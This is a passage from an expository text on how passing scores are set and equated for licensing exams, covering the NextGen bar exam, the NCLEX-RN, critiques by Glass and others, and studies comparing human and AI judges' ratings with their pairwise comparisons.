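This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a candidate and a question in place of two responses. A candidate has a 2/3 chance of answering correctly when ability exceeds difficulty by log 2, or about 0.69. If the bookmarked question has a difficulty of 0.5, the cut score is an ability of 1.19. If the examiners had used a 1/2 chance instead, the same bookmark would have given a cut score of 0.5. The judges would then need to place their bookmarks at a harder question to express the same standard, and it isn't obvious that people can adjust so precisely.

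The constant cancels here too, but the bookmark still fixes a pass mark, because the question that the judges chose serves as an anchor.

### Judging people and their work

Estimating how an imaginary person would answer a question is hard. Zieky and Perie recommend checking the result against the scores of real test takers. Other methods start from real people or their answers.

In the borderline group method, teachers name the pupils they consider borderline without looking at their test scores, and the median score of those pupils becomes the cut score. This is simple if the teachers know their pupils well. A teacher who doesn't may call a pupil borderline out of uncertainty, when that pupil could be excellent or very weak.

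In the contrasting groups method, judges classify candidates as qualified or unqualified, and the examiners calculate the share who are qualified at each score. Suppose that share is 50 per cent among candidates who score 60 and 75 per cent among those who score 70. If wrongly passing someone is as bad as wrongly failing someone, the cut score is 60. If wrongly passing someone is three times as bad, the cut score is 70, because there are three qualified candidates for every unqualified one at that score, so passing them all would do as much harm as failing them all.

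A developer with expert labels for a sample of replies could set a cutoff on a reward model's scores in the same way. The developer would set a higher cutoff the more harmful it considered a false acceptance.

For essays and other long answers, judges can inspect the work directly. In the Body of Work method, they read everything a candidate wrote and assign it to a level without knowing its score. The cut score is the score at which work is equally likely to be placed above or below the boundary. In paper selection, judges pick answers that a borderline candidate might have written, and the examiners look up the marks trained graders had already given them. Both methods would suit AI responses, because judges read actual replies instead of guessing how a system would perform.

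### The Hofstee compromise

A panel can follow any of these methods carefully and still recommend a score that fails nearly everyone. To avoid this, the Dutch psychologist Willem Hofstee suggested asking each judge for the lowest and highest pass marks they would accept, and the lowest and highest failure rates.

Suppose the panel's lowest and highest pass marks average 60 and 70, and its lowest and highest failure rates average 10 and 30 per cent. On a graph of failure rate against pass mark, the examiners draw a line from the lowest mark and highest failure rate (60, 30 per cent) to the highest mark and lowest failure rate (70, 10 per cent). They then plot the percentage of candidates who would actually fail at each pass mark. The cut score is the pass mark where the two lines cross. If a pass mark of 60 would fail 14 per cent of the group, and each extra mark would fail another 2 per cent,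 the lines cross at 64, where 22 per cent fail.

If a weaker group takes the test, and a cut score of 60 would fail 22 per cent of them, the same four numbers give a cut score of 62. Hofstee's method therefore mixes an absolute standard with a relative one, and a weaker group gets a lower cut score. Examiners can avoid this by setting the score once and keeping it for later groups, or by using the method only to check a score they set another way.

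### One total or separate hurdles

When a test has several parts, examiners must also decide whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Compensatory scoring allows this, while conjunctive scoring requires candidates to pass every part. Zieky and Perie give the example of a test with cut scores of 26 in geometry and 30 in algebra. A student who scores 20 in geometry and 36 in algebra passes under compensatory scoring, because the total of 56 equals the sum of the two cut scores, but fails under conjunctive scoring, because 20 is below the geometry cut score.

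Compensatory scoring is usually more reliable, because a long test measures more consistently than a short one and bad luck on a single part can't fail a candidate by itself. A candidate with a 90 per cent chance of passing each of four parts would pass all four only 66 per cent of the time, if luck on each part were independent. But some weaknesses shouldn't be offset by strengths elsewhere. Zieky and Perie give the example of a language test, where reading English very well does not make up for being unable to speak it.

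The rule that a reply with the wrong maximum dose fails is conjunctive. If a developer only added up rubric points, the scoring would be compensatory, and a reply that gave too high a maximum dose could still pass because of its friendly tone and good warning about alcohol.

### What makes a passing score defensible

Early standard setters often assumed that a correct cut score existed and that a panel's average estimated it. According to Cizek, measurement specialists gradually abandoned this assumption. Zieky and Perie say that no "true" cut score exists, so even perfectly trained judges with a perfect method could not find one. Different groups of equally competent people are likely to set different cut scores, because a cut score expresses their opinions.

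Cizek compares standard setting to due process in law, where a decision gets its legitimacy from the rules that produced it. On this view, examiners defend a passing score by showing that qualified judges followed a rational procedure and that others can check the record. The testing profession's 1985 standards already called for much of this, including the reasons for the cut score, the qualifications of the people who set it, and how often candidates are likely to be wrongly passed or failed.

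A sound procedure doesn't guarantee a sensible standard. Every judge on a panel of experienced lawyers might overrate a skill that hardly matters to clients, and the record would still show no flaw in the procedure. Due process protects candidates from a careless or self-interested decision, and it lets critics see where to object. It doesn't establish whether a second panel would agree, or whether the result is still arbitrary, as Glass charged.

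### Three days in Chicago

In May 2025 a panel of American lawyers went through most of this process for a new licensing exam. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a non-profit, writes the Uniform Bar Examination, which most US states use to license lawyers. The NCBE was replacing it with a version called NextGen, which puts more weight on practical skills such as drafting a memo or advising a client. NextGen uses a new scale, from 500 to 750, so each state needed a new passing score.

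NCBE's *The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) also describes the new exam's move from relative grading of written answers, in which an answer's mark depends on the other answers in the pile, to marking against a rubric. In a trial in January 2024, 61 graders marked about 37,000 answers this way. For 44 per cent of the answers, two graders each gave a mark independently, and about 30 per cent of those answers needed a further decision to settle the mark.

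NCBE ran the standard-setting workshop with a research firm, the Human Resources Research Organization. Eighty-four panelists from 40 jurisdictions came to Chicago, including newly admitted lawyers, law teachers, graders and judges, according to NCBE's magazine, The Bar Examiner. Schwartz (2025), who directs NCBE's work on test measurement, gives the fullest account. More than two-thirds of the panelists had held a licence for at least 16 years, and more than 80 per cent had recently worked with new lawyers. They sat in four rooms, which shared some material so that the organisers could compare their judgements. The panelists also had real answers from more than 2,000 people who had sat the July 2024 bar exam and taken a full-length prototype that October.

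On the first day the panelists defined the borderline candidate, whom bar examiners call the minimally qualified candidate. Smith (2025), NCBE's chief product officer, writes that people tend to first imagine an ideal lawyer or a star graduate. The organisers kept reminding the panelists to focus on what the public needs for its protection. The panel settled on someone who can provide "minimally safe and competent legal services", handling routine, uncontested matters with little supervision. This lawyer can spot the main issues in a client's problem and do basic research, but needs help with complex court documents and with judging how strong a case is.

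The panelists then used a modified Angoff method for the multiple-choice questions. They estimated what percentage of minimally qualified candidates would answer each one correctly, discussed their estimates and rated the questions again.

On the second day, the panel used paper selection to set thresholds for the written answers. For each question, every panelist picked two real answers that seemed to come from a candidate who had barely passed, without knowing what marks the answers had received. If the two had earned a 3 and a 4, the threshold for that question fell between those marks. The panelists again discussed their choices and could change them in a second round.

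On the third day, the panelists reviewed the results so far and then gave their limits for passing scores and failure rates, as in the Hofstee method. NCBE used these limits only to check the other results. Schwartz reports that the three methods "converged closely", that the rooms were consistent with each other, and that a substantial majority of panelists said in surveys that they were confident about the process. He doesn't give the score each method produced. The agreement with Hofstee's method is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the panelists had just seen the results of the other two methods when they named their limits.

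### How the panel's judgement became a range

NCBE then combined the workshop's results with other evidence. It compared the scores of people who had taken both the old exam and the prototype, and it modelled how many candidates would pass at different cut scores. An advisory panel and NCBE's board reviewed the combined evidence. In November 2025, NCBE's *Guidance Brief on the Recommended NextGen UBE Passing Score Range* recommended a passing score between 610 and 620.

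States that used the old bar exam had passing scores between 260 and 270. NCBE's *Recommended Passing Score Range for the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination (NextGen UBE)* (2025) matches these point by point to scores on the new exam, so that 260 becomes 610, 261 becomes 611 and so on. A state could therefore keep its existing standard. The brief explains that a range lets each state weigh its own policies, and that a statistical comparison of the two exams was not enough by itself because they contain such different kinds of questions.

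Ten points on this scale is less than the standard error of measurement, the typical chance variation in one person's score, which NCBE's 2026 report puts at about 11.5 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, a candidate whose scores would average 615 over many sittings has about a two-in-three chance of passing where the bar is 610 and about a one-in-three chance where it is 620. The exam can't reliably distinguish a candidate who would average 610 from one who would average 620, yet a state that sets the bar at 610 instead of 620 roughly doubles the chance that a candidate midway between them passes.

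### What the critics wanted to know

The ABA Journal's *NCBE offers scoring range on new bar exam* reported the reactions of two law professors who study licensing. Joan Howarth welcomed the work. She said passing rates in many states had come from "intuition, protectionist politics and tradition" more than from measurement, and that this was perhaps the first serious standard setting at the national level. But she and Deborah Jones Merritt said NCBE had not published a report like those other professions routinely issue, or like those California and Oregon had issued for their own bar exams.

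Merritt asked how the advisory panel had weighed protecting clients from poor lawyers, which favors a high passing score, against having more lawyers to meet demand, which favors a lower one. She also asked whether the panelists had agreed that this was the right range, how it compared with current pass rates, and whether the people setting the standard had taken the exam, which she called good practice.

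Smith replied that the workshop's panelists had each completed one of four overlapping samples of the exam. She said the advisory panel had reviewed the workshop's results, the comparison with the old exam, the prototype data, the projected pass rates and the range that NCBE's measurement staff proposed. NCBE had also given the states further technical research. Her reply at least partly answers the question about taking the exam, but she didn't explain how the advisory panel weighed protecting clients against the supply of lawyers.

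Steven Foster, a director of academic achievement, objected on other grounds while the exam was still in development. He criticised using recent graduates' performance as the baseline for the new standard and argued for a standard built on explicit criteria. The workshop partly meets this objection, because the panelists started from a description of competence. However, the recommended scores match the old range point for point, which supports his objection.

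NCBE published its long report in May 2026, two months before the first sitting. In it, NCBE names outside experts who reviewed the work, including Cizek, and argues that a trial completed by 1,500 people in January 2026 confirmed the range. The trial showed that the questions were about as hard as before and the scores about as consistent, which is good evidence that 610 on the new form means much the same as 610 on the prototype. But the trial provided little evidence about whether a lawyer who scores 610 is competent, which still depends on the panel's judgement.

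NCBE's accounts also differ in small ways. Schwartz counts 40 jurisdictions at the workshop, while the guidance brief gives 43. Smith says the advisory panel consisted of the exam's steering committee and NCBE's board, but the 2026 report lists five people, only two of whom were on the board. These differences don't affect the range, but outsiders have to rely on such details when the defence of a score rests on the record.

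### What the states chose

By August 2026, 25 states and territories had announced a passing score, all within the range. NCBE's *NextGen UBE Minimum Passing Scores* lists five at 610, six at 616 and nine at 620, with the others in between.

Not every state kept its old standard. The Washington Supreme Court's *In the Matter of the NextGen Bar Exam* (2025) aims for a passing score similar to the old exam's, but the court also cut the old exam's score by six points to match the new one, FindLaw reports. It let people who had taken the test since 2020 reapply if they now qualified, so some became eligible for a licence without retaking it. Illinois raised its standard. Illinois Courts' *Illinois Supreme Court announces passing score requirement for NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) gives a score of 620, although the state's old passing score of 266 corresponds to 616. Oregon chose 615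 for the first sitting and 620 after that. California will switch in July 2028, and its supreme court has ordered a standard equivalent to the present one, as the Daily Journal's *California Supreme Court approves NextGen bar exam beginning in July 2028* reports.

NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) reports that 2,640 people completed the first sitting, in the last week of July 2026. They received a single total score and no section scores, as The Bar Examiner (2026) explains. The exam is therefore compensatory, meaning that good writing can make up for shaky knowledge of the law, and vice versa.

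NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026) gives the results for the six states that used the new exam, alongside those for the old exam a year earlier:

| State | Passing score, July 2025 | Passing score, July 2026 | Its equivalent on the old scale | Pass rate, July 2025 | Pass rate, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 266 | 616 | 266 | 58% | 63% |
| Idaho | 270 | 616 | 266 | 81% | 80% |
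| Maryland | 266 | 616 | 266 | 63% | 69% |
| Missouri | 260 | 610 | 260 | 79% | 77% |
| Oregon | 270 | 615 | 265 | 75% | 80% |
| Washington | 266 | 610 | 260 | 72% | 74% |

Washington's figure is hard to interpret. Equipment failures forced the state to abandon the July exam. Hill (2026) reports in *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund* that 171 people took a makeup exam in September, while others could choose to be admitted without one. Idaho and Oregon had lowered their standards, so a rise there would be expected.

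The other three, Connecticut, Maryland and Missouri, kept theirs. The pass rate rose by five points in Connecticut and six in Maryland, and fell by two in Missouri. Over the same year, it fell in 28 of the 33 jurisdictions that gave the old exam both times. The new passing scores may be slightly easier to reach than the old ones. These states may also have had stronger candidates in 2026, or their candidates may have done better on practical tasks than on the old questions. Pass rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, or to tell whether 616 is high enough to protect clients. Testing whether it protects clients would require following lawyers who scored just above it to see how they handle their first cases.

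## Whether passing scores are reproducible and how they are carried between exams

Examiners are better at keeping a passing score constant from year to year than at agreeing on what it should be. The four groups of lawyers in Chicago gave consistent results, but they had the same organisers, training and description of a competent lawyer. A more demanding check is to have judges set the score again with a different method, or to have an independent panel set it.

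### One test, two passing scores

In 1976 Andrews and Hecht had eight judges set a passing score for a national certification exam twice, once with Nedelsky's method and once with Ebel's. The exam had 180 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and the design controlled for the order of the methods and for what the judges might remember. Glass reports that the judges expected a minimally competent person to get 69 per cent of the questions right when they used Ebel's method and 46 per cent when they used Nedelsky's.

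Glass then estimated how this gap would affect pass rates, assuming that the average candidate gets half the questions right and that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 22.5 questions. About 7 per cent would pass with Ebel's score and 63 per cent with Nedelsky's. These pass rates depend heavily on the assumed average. If candidates averaged 70 per cent, with the same spread, the pass rates would be 53 and 97 per cent, still 44 points apart although the judges and the questions were the same.

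Part of the gap arises because Nedelsky's ratings jump from 50 to 100 per cent. Shepard, in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, notes that comparisons have consistently found that Nedelsky's method sets lower standards than other methods based on judging test questions. Examiners can avoid this by choosing another method, so the 23-point gap is probably larger than they would find between two methods in common use today.

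But disagreement between methods is normal. *A Study of Judgmental Standard Setting Methods* (Washington, 1992) starts from earlier findings that the three most common techniques give different standards for the same exam. Richard Jaeger, a measurement specialist, reviewed such comparisons in 1989, came to the same conclusion, and advised examiners to use several methods and consider all the results. Cizek cites a 1986 catalogue of 38 methods, although three or four accounted for nearly all the use.

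### Whether judges can picture a borderline candidate

Angoff's method depends on judges knowing how borderline candidates would do on each question. In 1998 James Impara and Barbara Plake tested this with 26 teachers, who estimated how their own students would do on a science test their school district had written. These teachers knew their students far better than a licensing panel knows its candidates. Their estimates for the whole class were not very accurate, and those for the borderline students were worse.

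Random errors of this kind partly cancel when examiners add up the estimates, but errors that all the judges share do not. If every judge underestimates borderline candidates by five percentage points on every question, the passing score on a 100-question test will be five marks too low, however large the panel. The standard error would still be small, because the judges would agree closely.

A few unusually strict or lenient judges can change the pass rate considerably. O'Neill, Marks and Reynolds (2005), in *Re-Evaluating the NCLEX-RN Passing Standard*, describe how a panel of nine nurses rated 300 questions from the US licensing exam for registered nurses. The real ratings were confidential, so the article gives invented ones that resemble them. In the invented data, the judges' individual passing scores range from 53 to 69 per cent of the questions. O'Neill and colleagues applied each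 score to the abilities of real US-educated candidates taking the exam for the first time. The most lenient judge's score would pass about 82 per cent of them, and the strictest judge's about 20 per cent. The panel's average would pass 67 per cent, but leaving out the two strictest judges would raise that to 79 per cent.

When a passing score is near the middle of the ability range, many candidates are close to it, so even a small change in the score alters many results. Examiners who report only that judges differed by a few marks can therefore make a disagreement look smaller than it is.

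### Glass's charge and the replies

In a 1978 journal essay, Glass argued that every attempt to derive a passing score is "either blatantly arbitrary or derives from a set of arbitrary premises". He examined the available methods for the point where someone had to make a choice without a reason.

Some examiners start from 100 per cent and subtract an allowance for slips. One might allow 5 per cent and another 10, and Glass pointed out that this difference could raise the pass rate from, say, 10 to 50 per cent. Others look for the score that best separates people who already hold a licence from people who don't, but then the licensing board has to explain its own pass mark. Glass thought boards mostly responded to the supply of and demand for workers. Decision theorists choose the score that minimises the total loss from wrong passes and wrong failures, but someone has to assign a number to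 the loss from each kind of mistake.

The psychologist James Block tried to find a passing score by experiment. He taught matrix algebra to 91 eighth-graders, bringing different groups to different levels of mastery, and then measured what they had learned and how they felt about algebra. The group taught to 95 per cent mastery learned the most, while the group taught to 85 per cent liked the subject best. To choose a single passing score from these results, one has to decide how much weight to give each outcome.

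These objections rest on the claim that competence has no natural threshold. Glass compared minimal competence to the "minimal lethal dose", an idea that a toxicologist had rejected in 1927. No dose kills every animal while a slightly smaller one kills none. Glass argued that, likewise, no reading score separates people who can cope as parents from people who can't.

Glass proposed judging changes in performance. Teachers may not be able to say whether a level of reading is good, but they can say that a rise is good and a fall is bad. His example was a Florida school district that thought it was placing too many pupils, about 10 per cent, in classes for the intellectually disabled. In 1975 it replaced its rule, an IQ below 75, with a definition that combined several cutoffs. Many pupils moved into regular classes whose teachers had no training or materials for them, and after a chaotic month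 the district restored the old rule. Glass would have lowered the share to 7 or 8 per cent and watched what happened.

James Popham replied in 1978 that setting standards requires judgement but needn't be capricious. Shepard explains that the dispute came to centre on two meanings of "arbitrary", only one of which implies thoughtlessness. Toxicology supports Popham's view. The harm from a painkiller rises gradually with the dose, so regulators must use judgement to choose a maximum dose and a margin of safety. The limit isn't capricious, and a leaflet that only ranked doses from safer to less safe wouldn't help a patient much.

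Shepard accepts that judges can work carefully, but she doesn't think this answers Glass, because people just above and just below a cutoff are practically indistinguishable however conscientious the panel was. She is also cautious about the reply that a flawed standard is better than none, which holds only if somebody will make pass-fail decisions anyway and the standard does enough good to outweigh the harm from wrong decisions.

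Licensing usually meets the first of these conditions, since a state has to decide who may practise law or nursing. Evaluating a school programme often doesn't, because officials can compare results over time without passing or failing any pupil. Shepard notes that Glass's work began with a grant to study how to interpret large-scale assessments. His remedy of judging change suits that purpose best. It suits licensing less well, because a nurse who has improved since last year may still be unable to calculate a dose. Glass conceded that judging change brings the problem back in another form, because officials must still decide how large a decline they will tolerate.

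Writing in The Bar Examiner, Kane distinguishes the performance standard from the passing score. He agrees that statistics can't settle how good is good enough, and that the people responsible for policy have to decide. But evidence can count against the passing score they choose, even though no single score is uniquely right. For example, if the performance standard for a bar exam is that people who pass can handle routine matters with little supervision, and many who barely pass can't, the passing score is too low.

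Candidates rarely see how the passing score was set. The Bar Examiner's *Standard Setting 101* repeats an observation that applying a clear standard is a way of deciding "without appearing to decide". A candidate who fails by one point sees only that their score was below the cutoff, but they would have passed if the panel had set it one point lower.

### The dispute over the National Assessment

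The longest public argument about passing scores concerns the US National Assessment of Educational Progress. In the 1970s, nine judges spent three days deciding what percentage of pupils would have to answer each of its citizenship and social studies questions correctly to satisfy them, making more than 5,000 judgements in all. For about half the questions they wanted more than 80 per cent of pupils to succeed, and pupils generally did worse than that standard required. Glass asked whether the gap showed that schools were failing or that the judges were too optimistic.

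In 1988 Congress created a governing board for the assessment. The board soon adopted the basic, proficient and advanced levels and used a form of Angoff's method to set the cut scores. It hired Jaeger and two other evaluators to review the work, then ended their contract after they criticised it in 1991. In 1993 a panel of the National Academy of Education called the method fundamentally flawed, partly because the judges' ratings implied different cut scores for multiple-choice questions than for questions requiring a written answer.

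This criticism is more damaging than the charge of arbitrariness. People may reasonably disagree about how well a fourth-grader should read. But if the same judges' ratings, based on the same description, imply a high passing score on one type of question and a low one on another, it isn't clear that the final passing score represents the description at all.

A National Research Council committee repeated the criticism in 1999. The measurement specialist Ronald Hambleton and several colleagues replied that the board had worked carefully and followed accepted practice. In 2017 a National Academies committee found that the board's 1992 procedures were well documented and consistent with what specialists knew at the time. But it wanted more evidence that the descriptions, questions and cut scores matched, and advised the government to keep calling the levels a trial until that evidence was available.

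Officials could still use the levels to track changes in the share of pupils reaching a fixed score, whether or not "proficient" is the right word for that score.

### Equating and the Rasch model

Scores can show a trend only if they mean the same thing each time, even though the questions change. If this year's questions are harder, a candidate who gets 60 right is better than one who got 60 right last year. Equating adjusts scores statistically for such differences in difficulty. In a common design, examiners include some of last year's questions in the new test and use them to link the two tests.

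The Rasch model shows how the link works. In this model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the candidate's ability minus the question's difficulty. Suppose a candidate with ability b answers two questions, with difficulties d1 and d2, and gets exactly one of them right. The odds that it is question 1 are:

P(only question 1 right) / P(only question 2 right) = exp(b − d1) / exp(b − d2) = exp(d2 − d1)

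The candidate's ability cancels out, leaving a Bradley-Terry comparison between the two questions, in which the easier question usually "wins". If the model fits, strong and weak groups of candidates will therefore give the same difference in difficulty, apart from chance. Because they give only the difference, examiners have to set the zero point by convention, as with Bradley-Terry scores. They can, for example, make the average difficulty zero.

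That convention causes trouble if examiners apply it afresh each year, because a hard test and an easy one would both have an average difficulty of zero. The shared questions reveal the shift, as in this invented example:

| Shared question | Difficulty last year | Difficulty this year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

The shared questions look easier this year because the new questions are harder. Adding 0.5 to every ability and difficulty puts this year's results on last year's scale. A passing score of 0.2 on last year's scale corresponds to −0.3 on this year's scale.

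Suppose question 3 leaks and its difficulty this year comes out as 0.8. The average difference rises to 0.7, so every candidate's ability looks 0.2 higher than it should, and some people pass who should have failed. Examiners can catch this because question 3 has moved relative to the other two. If all three questions had leaked and become easier by the same amount, examiners couldn't detect the change by comparing them. O'Neill and colleagues say that, in general, the scale stays stable only while the questions keep their relative difficulty.

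Equating also preserves any error in the original passing score. If the panel set that score too low, the equated score on every later exam will also be too low, even if the equating is perfect.

### The nurses' exam

The US licensing exam for registered nurses, the NCLEX-RN, depends entirely on such a scale. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), which runs the exam, changed it from norm-referenced to criterion-referenced in 1982 and adopted the Rasch model. Since 1994 a computer has chosen each question to give the candidate about an even chance of answering correctly. Strong and weak candidates can therefore both get about half their questions right, so the difficulty of those questions is a much better guide to who should pass than the percentage correct.

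The passing standard took effect again on April 1, 2026, unchanged at 0.00 logits (NCSBN, 2026). A logit, the unit of the Rasch scale, is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. NCSBN's *2025 NCLEX Examination Statistics* (2026) warns that the zero point is arbitrary, so 0.00 does not mean "average" or "no knowledge". Practical nurses take a separate exam with a standard of −0.18 logits. The two exams draw on different questions and cover different work, so these numbers don't show which is harder to pass.

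Changes in a passing standard are meaningful when they are measured on a single scale. The registered nurses' standard rose in steps from −0.42 before April 1998 to 0.00 in April 2013, and NCSBN has kept it there at each review since. If a borderline candidate in early 1998 had a 50 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, a borderline candidate today has a 60 per cent chance.

These changes require judgment as well as statistics. O'Neill and colleagues point out that even if researchers knew how often nurses with each score made clinical errors, someone would still have to decide how many errors are acceptable. In December 2003, NCSBN's board had the panel's ratings, surveys of employers and educators, and forecasts of the pass rate. It raised the standard from −0.35 to −0.28 because newly licensed nurses were caring for sicker patients. The forecast drop in pass rates was about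 2.5 to 3 percentage points. In the first quarter under the new standard, the pass rate for first-time candidates with a US education was 88.5 per cent, down 1.6 points from a year earlier.

Individual results are fairly reproducible. The computer normally ends the exam when it is 95 per cent certain whether a candidate is above or below the standard. In 2025, 59 per cent of first-time candidates with a US education needed only the minimum number of questions, while about 21 per cent were so close to the standard that they had to answer the maximum. NCSBN estimates that if the whole group immediately took the exam again with different questions, 90 per cent of the results would be the same. This estimate assumes the standard is fixed, so it can't show whether another panel would have recommended 0.00.

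### Whether every standard is a norm in disguise

NCSBN's panel saw how well real candidates near the existing standard were expected to do on the questions, and its board looked at forecast pass rates. Because of practices like these, some specialists suspect that a criterion is really just a norm. Angoff remarked in the 1970s that norms underlie criterion-referenced judgements.

An experiment published by Brian Clauser and colleagues in 2009 gives the suspicion some support. Judges for a medical licensing exam rated questions with Angoff's method, then saw data on how candidates had performed and could revise their ratings. The researchers had altered the data for some questions. The judges moved their ratings substantially towards the data, and did so just as readily when it had been altered. They were therefore relying on information about the group, at least for the difficulty of individual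 questions, and had little independent knowledge to correct it.

Absolute and relative standards can still be told apart by what happens when the candidates change. A pass mark set one standard deviation below the average keeps the pass rate steady, but the pass rate on the nurses' exam can move. Among first-time candidates with a US education, it fell from 91.16 per cent in 2024 to 86.70 per cent in 2025 under the same standard. The annual report from Pearson, the company that delivers the exam, attributes the fall mainly to who took the exam and when. The board did not lower the standard, although it was due to review it in December 2025, near the end of that weaker year (NCSBN, 2025).

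So norms can help people choose a standard without being used in each decision to pass or fail. This distinction would disappear if a board reset its standard whenever the pass rate drifted, because the board would then in effect be fixing the pass rate. Standards also differ in how much they depend on norms. Toxicologists can set the maximum dose of a painkiller without knowing how often chatbots get it right, but a rule that a chatbot must state that dose correctly in 99 per cent of its answers might depend more on how accurate chatbots can be.

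### Comparing scripts across years

England's exam boards generally can't use shared questions to link one year's paper to the next, because they publish the papers after the exam. They usually rely on statistics about each year's candidates, alongside examiners' judgements. In another approach, judges compare one year's scripts with scripts from the previous year, for which the grade boundary is already known. The judges don't see the marks, and they say only which script is better. Ofqual, the regulator, piloted this approach with the boards in 2018 and 2019, and researchers at Cambridge Assessment have developed several versions of it.

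In a simple version from Cambridge, each judgement pairs one new script with one old script, and the researchers fit a curve to the results:

P(judge prefers the new script) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + k × (new mark − old mark))))

If the papers are equally hard, scripts with equal marks should each win half the time, so a should be zero. If a is 0.4 and k is 0.1, a new script has an even chance of beating an old one when it has four fewer marks, because 0.4 − 0.1 × 4 = 0. The new paper is therefore four marks harder, and if last year's boundary was 60, this year's should be 56.

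Here comparisons carry an absolute boundary from one exam to another, and no judge has to say whether a script deserves the grade. But the boundary may be imprecise. If the data were consistent with any value of *a* from 0.1 to 0.7, the boundary could be anywhere from 53 to 59, and a difference of a few marks can change many candidates' grades.

Judges also have to allow for the difficulty of the questions. In 1988 Frances Good and Michael Cresswell found that examiners tend to rate work on easier papers above equally good work on harder ones. If a new paper is harder, this bias would make its scripts look worse than they are, and judges would set the boundary too high. Adding more judges with the same bias wouldn't correct the error.

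Statistics of agreement can be misleading too. Some systems use earlier results to choose pairs that seem close in quality. Tom Bramley, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, showed with simulations that this adaptive pairing inflates the usual measure of reliability, which can seem acceptable even when the judges choose at random. Studies that choose pairs in advance avoid this inflation, but they still carry over last year's boundary and any errors in it.

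### Bar essays before the new exam

The older version of the Uniform Bar Examination, which many states still use, combines a ranking of essays with a separate test that sets the overall level of the scores. Graders in each state mark each essay relative to the others in that state, often from 1 to 6, and spread their marks across the scale. An essay that is average for its state therefore gets a middle mark, whether that state's essays are strong or weak.

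Examiners then convert the marks to the scale of the exam's multiple-choice section, which NCBE equates from one sitting to the next. They give the state's essay scores the same average and standard deviation as its candidates' multiple-choice scores. Suppose the essay totals in one state average 40 with a standard deviation of 6, and the multiple-choice scores average 138 with a standard deviation of 16:

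scaled essay score = 138 + 16 × (essay total − 40) / 6

An essay total of 37 is scaled to 130. A candidate with that total and a multiple-choice score of 135 has 265 and narrowly fails in a state that requires 266. In a state where the multiple-choice average is 146 and everything else is the same, an essay total of 37 is scaled to 138, because the same rank earns a higher scaled score when the other candidates know more law. The candidate then passes with 273.

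This is reasonable if groups that do better on multiple-choice questions also write better essays, but it can't detect a change in writing alone. If every law school in a state taught its students to write much better memos, and their multiple-choice scores stayed the same, the state's average essay score would not rise.

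## Experiments on how people and AI judges score and compare

People tend to compare answers more consistently than they score them, which is the main argument for collecting comparisons. The strength of this argument depends on how much error people make in each task.

### When comparing beats scoring

In experiments with crowd workers on a variety of tasks, Shah and colleagues found that a single mark was often much noisier than a single comparison (*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, 2014). They were testing the argument that scores provide more information because a mark out of 100 can take about a hundred values, a comparison can take only two, and any two marks also show which is higher. This argument assumes that a comparison worked out from two marks contains the same errors as one that a person makes directly. A later paper by the group, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*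 (2015), also tested this assumption by experiment and rejected it. Comparisons give more accurate estimates only if their noise is low enough, so the better format depends on the task.

Some of the extra noise in scores comes from raters using the scale differently. Suppose reply A is truly one point better than reply B on a 7-point scale. Raters differ in strictness with a standard deviation of one point, and every score also contains a random error of the same size. If different raters score the two replies, the gap between the scores has a standard deviation of 2 points, and A gets the higher score 69 per cent of the time. If one rater scores both, that rater's strictness shifts both scores equally, so the standard deviation of the gap falls to 1.4 points and A gets the higher score 76 per cent of the time. A direct comparison also removes the effect of strictness, and seeing both replies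 at once may reduce the random error too.

*Who can we trust?* (2026), citing earlier work, describes comparisons by AI judges as more stable than their scores and closer to human judgement. But differences in strictness between judges are a weaker reason to prefer comparisons when the judges are AI, because a developer can have one model with one prompt score every response. The model's strictness then doesn't affect how the responses rank.

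### Ratings and rankings of the same responses

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and comparisons of the same responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Human annotators and GPT-3.5-Turbo, a now outdated OpenAI model, rated single responses from 1 to 7. Separately, they compared pairs of responses and could call the two equal. The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons, so that a response rated 5 beat one rated 4, and two responses rated 5 tied.

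The results differed from the direct comparisons in 59 per cent of 500 human cases and 58 per cent of about 42,000 AI cases. (The paper's introduction swaps the two figures.) Its detailed results show what kind of disagreement this was:

| | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats gave the same result | 41% | 42% |
| One format gave a tie and the other a winner | 45% | 49% |
| The formats gave opposite winners | 14% | 9% |

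Most disagreements between the ratings and the comparisons involve a tie. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave most responses a 5 or a 6, so 57 per cent of its pairs tied on ratings. Its comparisons also contained many ties, because the team showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the verdict changed. When both formats produced a winner, the winner was the same about two-thirds of the time.

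People also disagree with each other when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others, counting half an agreement when only one side called a tie, and found 63 per cent agreement. Applying the same rule to the human column of the table also gives about 63 per cent, so switching formats changed the results about as much as switching annotators did.

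The team next tested whether the format affects which system looks better. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions. Human evaluators judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When evaluators compared answers directly, unselected Alpaca responses won 33.9 per cent of the time, the ratings-trained model's picks 39.2 per cent, and the comparison-trained model's picks 45.1 per cent. When they rated answers instead, the ratings-trained model's picks gained 5.0 points over unselected responses, and the comparison-trained model's picks gained 4.3.

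Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation method favours the system selected by that same method, but the evidence is strong for only one of the two methods. With 553 instructions, a win rate has a standard error of about two points, so a 0.7-point lead could easily be chance. The clearer finding is that the comparison-trained model gained 11.2 points by one measure and 4.3 by the other. Neither figure measures the share of acceptable answers, because the team converted even the ratings into wins over another model.

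### Irrelevant features and hidden differences

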